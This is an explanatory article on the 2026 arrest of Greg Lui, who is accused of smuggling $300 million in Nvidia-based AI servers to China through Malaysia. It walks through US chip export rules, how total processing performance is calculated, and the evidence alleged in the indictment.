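# The arrest of Greg Lui over the alleged smuggling of $300 million in Nvidia servers to China

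## The arrest and the terms needed to follow the case

On 1 October 2026 federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the 38-year-old owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of computer servers to China. The servers contained graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Companies, universities and governments use them to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. US law requires a license to send the more powerful ones to China. The Department of Justice announced the arrest the same day in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a press release with statements from five officials.

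Lui, also known as Yiu Kong Lui, lives in San Gabriel and owns Earthmade Computer Inc. in nearby City of Industry. The local news site MyNewsLA reported the accusation in *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026). Prosecutors allege that from 2023 to 2024 Lui and others used Earthmade to buy servers from US manufacturers and gave the manufacturers false documents about where the servers were going. The servers allegedly went first to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, to which they could be exported without a license, and then to China, for which a license was required. A federal grand jury charged Lui with conspiring to violate export-control law, smuggling goods out of the US and conspiring to launder money.

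Lui is the only person whose arrest the department announced. Neither Earthmade nor Nvidia, the California company that dominates the market for AI chips, faces a charge. Kovar (2026) noted in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that the department did not say who built the servers. The department's summary of the case describes the chips only as US-made GPUs, and the link to Nvidia comes from press accounts such as Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Nvidia responded to the arrest by calling smuggling a losing proposition and saying that its cooperation with law enforcement had already led to prosecutions, according to Сизов (2026) in *Американця звинувачують у незаконному постачанні чіпів Nvidia до Китаю*, a Ukrainian report. Singh (2026) wrote in *US alleges California man smuggled export-controlled servers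 to China* that Reuters could not reach Lui and that Earthmade did not immediately answer its request for comment.

### What an AI server is

An AI server is a computer built around several GPUs, commonly eight. Its ordinary processors mostly supply the GPUs with data, and the GPUs do the arithmetic, which is largely multiplying big tables of numbers. Each entry in the resulting table can be calculated independently, so a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once finishes far faster than one that does a few at a time.

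Manufacturers put several GPUs in one machine partly because a large model does not fit on one chip. A model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, needs 350 gigabytes to store them at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, commonly came with 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes five H100s. Eight provide 640 gigabytes, which leaves room for the model's working data.

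When a model is split across several chips, they must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Inside an eight-GPU H100 server, Nvidia's own links carry data between the chips at roughly nine times the speed of the network connection that typically joins each GPU to other servers. Nvidia therefore supplies the eight GPUs mounted and wired together on one board, and server makers such as Supermicro and Dell add the central processors, cooling and case. Data centers buy the finished servers and connect several, sometimes thousands, for jobs too big for one.

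A complete server of this kind weighs about 130 kilograms. A few loose chips fit in a suitcase, but hundreds of servers travel as air or sea freight, with purchase orders, packing lists and customs declarations. Much of the Lui case concerns the contents of those documents.

US officials say they control these servers because the same hardware can recommend products to shoppers or run a weapons simulation. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security issued seven weeks after Lui's arrest, lists the military and intelligence activities that advanced models could support: developing weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. In an earlier indictment of four men over Nvidia chips shipped through Malaysia and Thailand, prosecutors alleged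 more specifically that China's military wanted the chips for designing and testing weapons (Fortune, 2025).

Neither the list nor the earlier allegation is evidence of who used the servers in the Lui case. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said in the Justice Department's release that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but the one shipment that prosecutors described in detail allegedly ended up with a "China-based buyer", which could as easily be a private company. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) noted that the FBI's claim had not been proven in court. Prosecutors may not need to prove it for the export charge to succeed, because the license requirement for advanced chips going to China covers private buyers as well as the state.

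### From Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong

A hypothetical sale can illustrate some of the terms used in export law. Suppose a dealer in Los Angeles sells an AI server to a trading company in Kuala Lumpur, which has agreed to supply it to a Malaysian data center. Sending the server out of the United States is an export. The trading company is the consignee, the party named in the shipping documents to receive the goods. The data center is the end user because it will run the server. Often one company is both consignee and end user. When they are different companies, the exporter has to consider the end user too, because a sale can require a license based on who will use the server as well as where it is going.

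A year later the data center sells the server to a company in Hong Kong. Shipping it there from Kuala Lumpur is a reexport, meaning a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. A sale to a second Malaysian company would have been a transfer within the country, which the rules also cover. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main body of US export rules, apply to everything on US soil and, abroad, to US-origin goods and many foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for these purposes since 2020. So if the server is powerful enough to need a license for China, the Malaysian seller needs one to ship it to Hong Kong.

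The resale is lawful only with that license. Otherwise, the server's arrival in Hong Kong is a diversion, which is the delivery of controlled goods to a country or user other than the one declared or permitted. The Los Angeles dealer sold in good faith to a real customer in Malaysia, so the dealer has not smuggled anything.

The example changes if the Hong Kong company was the buyer all along and the crate stops in Kuala Lumpur only to change planes. Moving goods through an intermediate country in this way is called transshipment, a routine part of the freight business on which ports such as Singapore depend. But under the EAR, an item that will pass through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the second, so the dealer needed a license for Hong Kong before the crate left Los Angeles. If the dealer knew where the crate was going and still named a Malaysian data center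 on the form, the paperwork disguised an unlicensed export to China.

In both versions the server takes the same route to the same city, but the dealer's knowledge when the crate left is different. Freight records alone will rarely show what the dealer knew, so the government's allegation, as reported by IANS, that Lui knew the true end users were in China is important. If prosecutors can prove only that servers reached China, they will have shown a diversion without showing that Lui intended it.

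The example also shows why a buyer might route an order through a third country. A US manufacturer that receives an order for Shanghai will ask for a license. In 2023 and 2024, the same order for Kuala Lumpur could go through without one if the form listed an acceptable end user. The control then depended heavily on whether the customer had told the truth about what would happen to the servers overseas after the manufacturer had been paid.

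### Who investigates and who prosecutes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the EAR, decides on license applications and enforces most export controls. In a smuggling case, it can confirm whether the goods needed a license and whether anyone had obtained one. BIS has its own investigators in its Office of Export Enforcement. It can use administrative proceedings, which require no criminal trial, to fine a company or bar it from receiving US exports, but BIS cannot send anyone to prison.

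The Justice Department's National Security Division handles espionage, terrorism and export-control cases. It works with federal prosecutors in the district where a case is brought, which here is the Central District of California in Los Angeles. The division's head, John A. Eisenberg, described its task in the department's release as protecting America's advantage in chips from "illegal diversion by our economic and military adversaries". The prosecutors choose which charges to seek, present evidence to the grand jury and have to prove the case if it goes to trial.

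The FBI gathers much of that evidence. Its agents can interview witnesses, trace payments, carry out search warrants and make arrests. Rozhavsky, who spoke for the bureau, is assistant director of its Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, which suggests that the FBI regards the alleged sales as a foreign intelligence matter as well as customs fraud. The release also included a statement from the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, the investigative arm of the Defense Department's inspector general.

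### What an indictment establishes

An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens. The US Constitution requires one for serious federal crimes unless the defendant waives it. The jurors meet in secret and hear only the prosecution's evidence. No judge presides, and no defense lawyer is present. The Supreme Court has held that prosecutors need not present evidence that favors the accused. If at least 12 jurors find probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime, they return the indictment.

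In Lui's case they did so on Tuesday, 29 September. The indictment stayed sealed until after the arrest two days later, a common precaution when prosecutors fear a suspect might flee or destroy records.

The accusation therefore has some basis, because a group of citizens saw evidence and thought it sufficient for the case to proceed. The defendant also learns from the indictment which crimes the government intends to prove. The indictment does not establish that any of the alleged events took place. Lui is presumed innocent, and to convict him at trial, all 12 jurors would have to agree that the government had proved his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. They would hear his side, and his lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses and challenge the documents.

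Press statements are even weaker evidence. The Justice Department's headline says Lui was arrested "for smuggling", without "alleged", and Rozhavsky spoke of a "clear violation" of export law. Officials can choose such words on the day of an arrest, but a trial jury must decide on the evidence presented in court.

### Why the documents say "Super Intelligence"

Rozhavsky also said that Lui had allegedly sold "American Super Intelligence technology", referring to servers with GPUs in them. The phrase could mislead readers. As Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, technology companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities.

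The wording comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the day the grand jury returned the indictment. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House argued that the old name undersold what the technology could now do. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had used the new name at the United Nations a week before signing the order and then polled his social media followers, who preferred it to "superior intelligence".

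The order defines SI the same way federal law already defines AI, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. The law firm Wiley stressed in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless someone amends them. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition to put before Congress.

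Documents about chip smuggling therefore use "AI" or "SI" depending on their date. In March 2026, when the government charged a co-founder of Supermicro in a separate case, the Department of Justice titled its announcement *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. By October the department was writing "SI". BIS explained the change in a footnote to its November rule, but the same document mentions the Biden-era "AI Diffusion Rule" and lists the director of the bureau's "AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division" as a contact. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence", Giella reported. In the papers of the Lui case, SI and AI mean the same thing.

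## US export rules for Nvidia chips from 2022 to October 2026

Whether an exporter needed a US license for an AI server depended on how powerful its chips were, which country it was going to and who would receive it. BIS changed all three criteria between 2022 and 2026, so the rules for a shipment depended on its date. The shipments that prosecutors allege in Lui's case, which Kovar dated to 2023 and 2024, fall before and after the biggest revision.

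### The October 2022 controls and the chips made to fit under them

Until the summer of 2022, Nvidia could sell its best data-center chips to most Chinese customers without a license. On 31 August, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had sent it a letter requiring a license for sales to China of the A100, its leading chip since 2020, and the forthcoming H100. The letter bound only Nvidia, but six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced it with a rule that applied to all companies.

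The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, added two entries to the list of controlled goods. Entry 3A090 covered powerful chips and entry 4A090 covered computers containing them, so a server needed a license whenever the chips inside it did.

The rule restricted a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was on calculating speed and corresponded to 4,800 on the scale explained below. The second was on how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips. The law firm Covington (2022) gave this limit as 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and excluding traffic to memory. The A100's speed was exactly 600, and the H100's was 900.

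The license requirement applied to China and, from January 2023, to Macau. It covered reexports from other countries as well as direct shipments. BIS announced that it would review most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. It argued that China was using such chips to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and surveil its citizens.

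The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing only the speed at which its chips exchanged data. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, also at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Nvidia could sell both in China without a license. Engineers could partly make up for the slower link by arranging their work to send less data across it. By October 2023 BIS had concluded that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had restricted.

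### The October 2023 rule

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a revision of its rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision dropped the data-exchange threshold, so the A800 and H800 no longer escaped control by exchanging data more slowly (Squire Patton Boggs, 2023). Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now came under the strictest control, however fast it exchanged data.

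A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a license if its "performance density" was 5.92 or higher. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with modern three-dimensional transistors. BIS added this measure so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining a larger number of weaker chips. The A100, for example, has an area of 826 square millimeters and a performance density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have had a TPP of about 2,500, far below 4,800, but it would still have needed a license because its density would still have been 6.0. The TPP would have dropped below 1,600 only if the chip had been less than a third of an A100.

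A lower band covered data-center chips that were somewhat weaker or less dense. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold for part of that band. In April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for the H20 too, and that summer it agreed to grant them.

The 2023 rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the US government had ordered it to apply the new requirement immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and one other data-center chip. BIS had argued in the rule's text that long delays give Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

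The dates could matter in the Lui case if any of the alleged shipments took place in the first ten months of 2023, when an H100 server needed a license for China but an H800 server did not until late October. The RTX 4090, a card for gaming computers, did not need one until 17 November. It calculates faster than an A100 but has no fast link to other cards, so the 2022 rule did not cover it.

### Calculating total processing performance

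TPP measures how many calculations a chip can perform in a second, weighted by their precision. Commenters had complained to BIS that there were several ways to do the sum under the 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a single definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. Multiplying large tables of numbers consists almost entirely of repeating this step. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets already include the doubling, so an exporter can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input.

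The last factor stops a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting a different precision. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's results differ between precisions, the highest counts.

The Lui indictment reportedly names four Nvidia chips. Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds put all of them over the threshold:

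| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 (the version in eight-GPU servers) | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.3 |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | about 5,300 | 1.1 |
| RTX 5090 | 419 | about 6,700 | 1.4 |

The A100 exceeds the threshold by only 4%, which suggests that BIS set it with that chip in mind. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, so it is unlikely to have been in any shipment from 2023 or 2024.

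Readers can easily take the wrong input from a data sheet. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which assumes that half the numbers in a table are zeros the chip can skip. BIS requires the figure for dense tables, where the chip can't skip any numbers, which is half as large. Using the advertised figure by mistake doesn't change the outcome for the H100.

The RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs 330 trillion operations per second when it keeps its running totals as 16-bit numbers, but only 165 trillion when it keeps them as more accurate 32-bit numbers. The highest TPP counts, and for this card it is about 5,300, whether calculated from the 330 trillion figure or from the card's 8-bit speed of 661 trillion. An exporter who relied on the 165 trillion figure would have calculated a TPP of about 2,600 and might have wrongly decided that the card needed no license.

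### Why a server could go to Malaysia without a license

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups and uses them to set license requirements. The 2022 rule instead named China directly. In 2023 BIS extended the license requirement to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, which hold closer partners of the United States. Countries are in D:1 because of national security concerns, in D:4 because of missile proliferation and in D:5 because they are under a US arms embargo. China is in all three D groups. Israel is in D:4 but was exempt because it is also in A:6.

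BIS said it wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The wider requirement added countries such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, although BIS would generally approve applications for countries outside D:5. Malaysia and Singapore were in none of the groups covered. BIS extended the requirement to them only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

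Throughout 2023 and 2024, an exporter could send an H100 server to a Malaysian or Singaporean customer without applying to BIS for a license. Reexporting the server to China, a D:5 country, required a license that BIS would almost certainly have refused.

The rules also restricted some shipments to Malaysia and Singapore. From 17 November 2023, an exporter needed a license for any destination if it knew that the server was going to a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another D:5 country. BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers abroad. Under this provision, a sale to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a license, but a sale to a Malaysian-owned company did not. The exporter had to know who owned the customer, which a shipping address in Kuala Lumpur would not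 reveal.

BIS also required exporters to put the classification of controlled chips and servers on the commercial invoice. Foreign companies had asked for this because they could not always tell which US products were restricted. From then on, a Malaysian buyer would have seen from a properly completed invoice that a server was controlled, even though the shipment to Malaysia had needed no license.

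### Whether the gaming cards could have gone to China lawfully

The 2023 rule exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers if their TPP was below 4,800, because BIS did not want to require a license for every powerful graphics card in a home computer. The RTX 4090 exceeded that limit. In December 2023 Nvidia released a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

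BIS also created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which allowed some exports without a license if the exporter gave notice. It covered chips in the lower band and non-data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090. An exporter to China needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to object. If they did not, the exporter received a confirmation number to enter in the export filing. The exception excluded military buyers and uses.

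NAC would not have covered the A100 or H100, which Nvidia designed for data centers. It might not have covered a server full of gaming cards either. The exception applied to computers, but it excluded items designed or marketed for data centers that exceeded the upper limits. A rack-mounted server with eight RTX 4090s looks much more like a data-center product than a single boxed card does, but whether it counts as one is arguable.

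An exporter could use NAC only by telling BIS that the goods were going to China, so someone who declared a Malaysian end user while knowing the real buyer was Chinese could not have met its terms.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and Malaysia's permits

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers and required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere. Malaysia and Singapore were in the middle tier, where BIS planned to cap the computing power each country could import. The rule would also have controlled the weights of some AI models.

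Companies and several US allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security took another 18 months to remove it from the regulations, and wrote then that it had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster wrote that exporters had been unsure in the meantime which parts still applied, because some only restated older guidance. The rule does not apply to shipments from 2023 and 2024 because it did not yet exist.

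On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance US AI chips through the country needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The ministry had not previously listed the chips as strategic goods, so a company in Kuala Lumpur that sent an H100 server to Hong Kong without a US license violated American law but did not necessarily need Malaysia's permission. Malaysian customs officers therefore had less reason to stop such exports. The shipments alleged in the Lui indictment took place before the permit requirement.

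### The opening for H200 sales to China

US policy loosened on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, 141 gigabytes compared with 80. The government would receive 25% in return, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900, and Nvidia's newer B200 is well over it at about 36,000.

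The conditions require the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the US market. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. Samples from each shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory. Because Nvidia has the H200 made in Taiwan, the chips enter the United States before going to China, and the US government collects its 25% as a tariff on entry.

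BIS approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies under this policy from December 2025 to May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Companies had asked for 3.4 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), although some approved recipients were added to the list only after BIS had issued their licenses.

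Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The obstacle by then was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licenses came in August. Most of the chips that each company could buy under its US license had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

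Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without explanation that the company had since stopped selling them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong that month because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

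### Loosening and enforcement

The H200 approvals give defense lawyers and critics of the policy an obvious argument. Prosecutors describe the smuggling of H100 servers as a threat to national security, yet BIS has agreed to let Chinese companies, including some on a Pentagon list, buy hundreds of thousands of H200s, which are better chips. On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department made public a smuggling case involving both H100s and H200s. A trader who expects a banned chip to be licensed for export later may think smuggling it is worth the risk, and a judge may find it harder to see what harm the smuggling did.

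Licensed sales can also make investigators' work harder. When no Chinese company could lawfully own an H200, finding one in a Shenzhen data center was strong evidence of a violation. Now an investigator first has to check whether the chip was sold under a particular license. How well BIS reviews license applications also matters. Three people told The Information, for its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

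The government answers that controlled sales differ from uncontrolled ones. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Kessler argued that export controls should change as technology does, and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. With a licensed sale, BIS knows the buyer, the number of chips and the security measures at the site. It has none of this information about a server exported with a false end user on the form. Exporters would also have no reason to pay the 25% or submit to laboratory tests if they could ignore the conditions without penalty.

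That is a good reason to keep prosecuting unlicensed exports, but it is less convincing as a measure of the damage from a given shipment, because the H100 is no more dangerous in China than the H200. A legal supply might also have reduced demand for smuggled chips, but Beijing's import limits have kept most of that supply in warehouses.

None of this should protect anyone from prosecution for exports in 2023 or 2024. The January 2026 policy applies from its effective date, and it changed only how BIS reviews applications. Exporters still need a license, and shipping without one is a violation even if BIS would have approved the shipment.

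The Supreme Court has rejected such a defense even where the government had lifted a restriction completely. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), prosecutors accused a company of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia during an arms embargo. The president had ended the embargo before the indictment, but the court held that the company could still face charges for its earlier conduct. It reached the same result in *United States v. Hark* (1944), a case about wartime price controls. The government had revoked the regulation, but it could still punish earlier violations because the law that authorized the regulation remained in force. The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the chip rules, is still in force.

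A defendant could raise the H200 policy at sentencing, when a judge considers how serious the offense was. But the policy applies only to direct shipments from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for servers going to China from Malaysia or Singapore.

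## The scheme alleged in the indictment

News reports of 1 and 2 October 2026 cover only part of the indictment and largely restate the prosecutors' account of it. They trace one order of 27 servers from Los Angeles to a buyer in China, but give only totals for the rest of the alleged trade.

### Earthmade and the other alleged participants

Singh reported that Earthmade is closely held, meaning a few people own it and its shares don't trade on an exchange. Such companies rarely publish accounts, so outsiders have little to compare with the sums in the indictment.

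Earthmade buys computers from manufacturers and resells them to other businesses. Kovar found that its website offered a wide range of servers based on Supermicro machines, one Dell server, and several Nvidia products, including a GPU and networking switches. Because the listings are from October 2026, they don't show which manufacturers allegedly sold servers to the company two years earlier.

Server makers often sell through resellers, which find customers, combine products from several suppliers and handle delivery. The manufacturer may never deal with the company that will use its servers, and it relies on the reseller for much of what it knows about that company. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others abused this reliance.

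The Business Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* (2026) refers to co-conspirators whom the authorities did not identify. The government alleges that at least one helped Lui arrange the January 2024 shipment. One, possibly the same person, later wrote to a Malaysian official about it.

Two Malaysian companies allegedly paid Earthmade more than $176 million, but reports differ on what kind of companies they were. Kovar and IANS call them shipping companies. *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* says only that they were "involved in shipments", which could also describe a trading company that bought or received the servers. A freight company normally charges for moving goods and has no reason to pay the seller for them, so the payments would themselves be strange if the two companies were carriers. If they were instead the declared buyers,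 the payments would look like ordinary trade, and investigators would need other evidence to show that the servers were meant for someone else.

### The allegedly false documents

Lui and his co-conspirators allegedly gave manufacturers documents stating that the servers were for permitted end users in places where they could be sent without a license. By January 2024, the license requirement depended on the end user as well as the location, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license.

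Manufacturers commonly ask for an end-user statement, in which the customer names the company that will use the equipment, gives the address where it will be installed and promises not to reexport it without permission. A manufacturer can check that the company exists and that the address is a data center, but it can't easily check in advance whether the servers will stay there, so it relies on the customer's honesty.

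A reseller can unknowingly pass on a false statement, for instance one written by a customer in Kuala Lumpur. According to the published accounts, Lui and his co-conspirators provided the documents. It is not clear from them who wrote the documents, whose signature they carried or whether a real company had agreed to be named. Those details would help a jury decide whether Earthmade deceived the manufacturers or was itself deceived. The government alleges that Lui knew the customers were in China.

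The export declaration could also matter. For a shipment of this value, the exporter or its agent normally has to file one electronically with the US government, naming the ultimate consignee and the country of ultimate destination. The news accounts describe false papers given to manufacturers but do not quote the declaration for the 27 servers.

### The order for 27 servers

In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers worth about $7.6 million from a US manufacturer. He and a co-conspirator then allegedly arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. If so, the manufacturer may have made what was on paper a domestic sale to a Californian company, leaving Earthmade's side to handle the export.

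According to MyNewsLA, a packing list that traveled with the servers indicated that they contained export-controlled GPUs that could not go to China without a license.

The list apparently described the goods correctly, so the alleged deception did not involve the contents of the crates. In some smuggling cases, the shipper labels controlled chips as something harmless, and a customs officer who opens the box can see that the label is false. An officer in Los Angeles who compared these servers with the list would have found controlled machines on their way to a country that could lawfully receive them, and would have seen a problem only if they knew about the next leg of the journey.

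The packing list helps the prosecution because it warned that the goods may not go to China, which makes it harder for anyone who handled the paperwork to claim ignorance of the restriction. It is weaker evidence that the sender intended the goods to go there, since an honest exporter shipping to a real Malaysian data center would have sent the same list.

In March 2024, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that the 27 servers had been transshipped to a China-based buyer. The email is the most direct evidence in the published accounts that the servers left Malaysia for a Chinese customer. The disclosure is puzzling, because people who have disguised a shipment's destination do not usually report it to a government.

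The official may have asked where the servers were and received the email in reply. Or the writer may have seen little risk in telling Malaysia, which did not introduce its permit requirement for US AI chips until July 2025. The published accounts do not support either explanation or include how US investigators obtained the email.

The dates also fit a planned stop in Kuala Lumpur better than a change of mind by a real Malaysian user. The email came no more than three months after the order, and in that time the manufacturer had to supply the servers, someone had to move about 3.5 metric tons of equipment across the Pacific, and the servers had to leave Malaysia again. A data center that bought 27 machines for its own use would hardly have finished installing them by then. However, a customer could have canceled at the last moment and left a trader looking for another buyer.

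The word "transshipped" also supports this reading, if the writer of the email used it. But it may be the prosecutors' paraphrase, and people in freight do not always use the term precisely.

Lui's lawyers could also contest the use of the email as evidence against him. He did not write it, and American courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true. Courts make an exception for statements that a member of a conspiracy makes during it and to advance it. Prosecutors would have to persuade the judge that telling a Malaysian official about a Chinese buyer advanced the scheme, or find another ground for admitting the email. They might not need to make this argument if they had freight records from Malaysia or testimony from the person who wrote the email.

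If Lui knew that the 27 servers were bound for China when they left Los Angeles, the first leg was an unlicensed export to China, although several news accounts describe the servers as going lawfully to Malaysia or Singapore and then illegally to China. If someone in Malaysia decided to divert the servers after they arrived, prosecutors would need to connect Lui to that decision.

### What the price suggests about the servers

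The $7.6 million for 27 servers works out to about $281,000 per server, or about $35,000 per GPU if each server has the usual eight. The per-GPU figure includes a share of the cost of the processors, memory, cooling and case.

This was roughly the going rate for a server with eight H100s in early 2024, when such servers commonly sold for $250,000 to $400,000. A server built around gaming cards would have cost far less. Eight RTX 4090s cost about $13,000 at Nvidia's US list price, and the other components would not have made up the difference. Servers with eight A100s, the older data-center chip, also usually sold for much less. The price suggests that the order was for H100s or something comparable, but it is not enough to identify the model, since memory and networking equipment can add tens of thousands of dollars.

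The $281,000 is apparently the price the manufacturer was to charge Earthmade. The prices Earthmade charged its customer for these servers and the buyer in China finally paid would show how much each party stood to gain. A large markup could also be evidence of knowledge, because a Malaysian data center that could order the same server from other suppliers would have little reason to pay much more for it.

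### Three sums of money

The published accounts contain three amounts, which measure different things:

| Amount | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About $7.6 million | The value of one order for 27 servers | January 2024 |
| More than $176 million | Payments to Earthmade from two Malaysian companies | January to October 2024 |
| More than $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled to China | 2023 to 2024 |

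Adding the three figures together would count some servers more than once. Earthmade received the $176 million, which presumably includes payment for some of the servers in the $300 million total. The 27 servers are probably included in all three figures, but the reports do not match that order to a particular payment.

The payments averaged nearly $18 million a month for ten months. The January order of 27 servers was a small part of the alleged business, equal to about 4% of the payments and 2.5% of the $300 million headline total. Proof that those servers reached China would not show where the others went.

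The payments are about $124 million less than the headline figure. Earthmade may have received other money in 2023 or late 2024, or from customers in other countries, such as Singapore. The totals may also use different prices. For example, Earthmade might buy a server for $280,000 and sell it to a Malaysian company for $300,000, and a Chinese customer might then pay $400,000. Any of these prices could reasonably be used as the server's value, but a total based on the last would be a third higher than one based on Earthmade's receipts. Markups of that size would still leave much of the $124 million unexplained. Prosecutors did not specify in the public statements which price they used.

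The Business Times describes servers that contained $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, while the US Department of Justice applies the $300 million figure to the servers themselves. GPUs account for most of the cost of an AI server, so the two descriptions are close but not equivalent.

None of these amounts is profit. Earthmade would have had to pay the manufacturers out of the $176 million, possibly most of it. Before freight and other expenses, a reseller keeping 5% would have made under $9 million, and one keeping 20% would have made about $35 million. Lui's personal share could be smaller if he split the proceeds with the alleged co-conspirators.

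### Whether the buyer was the Chinese government

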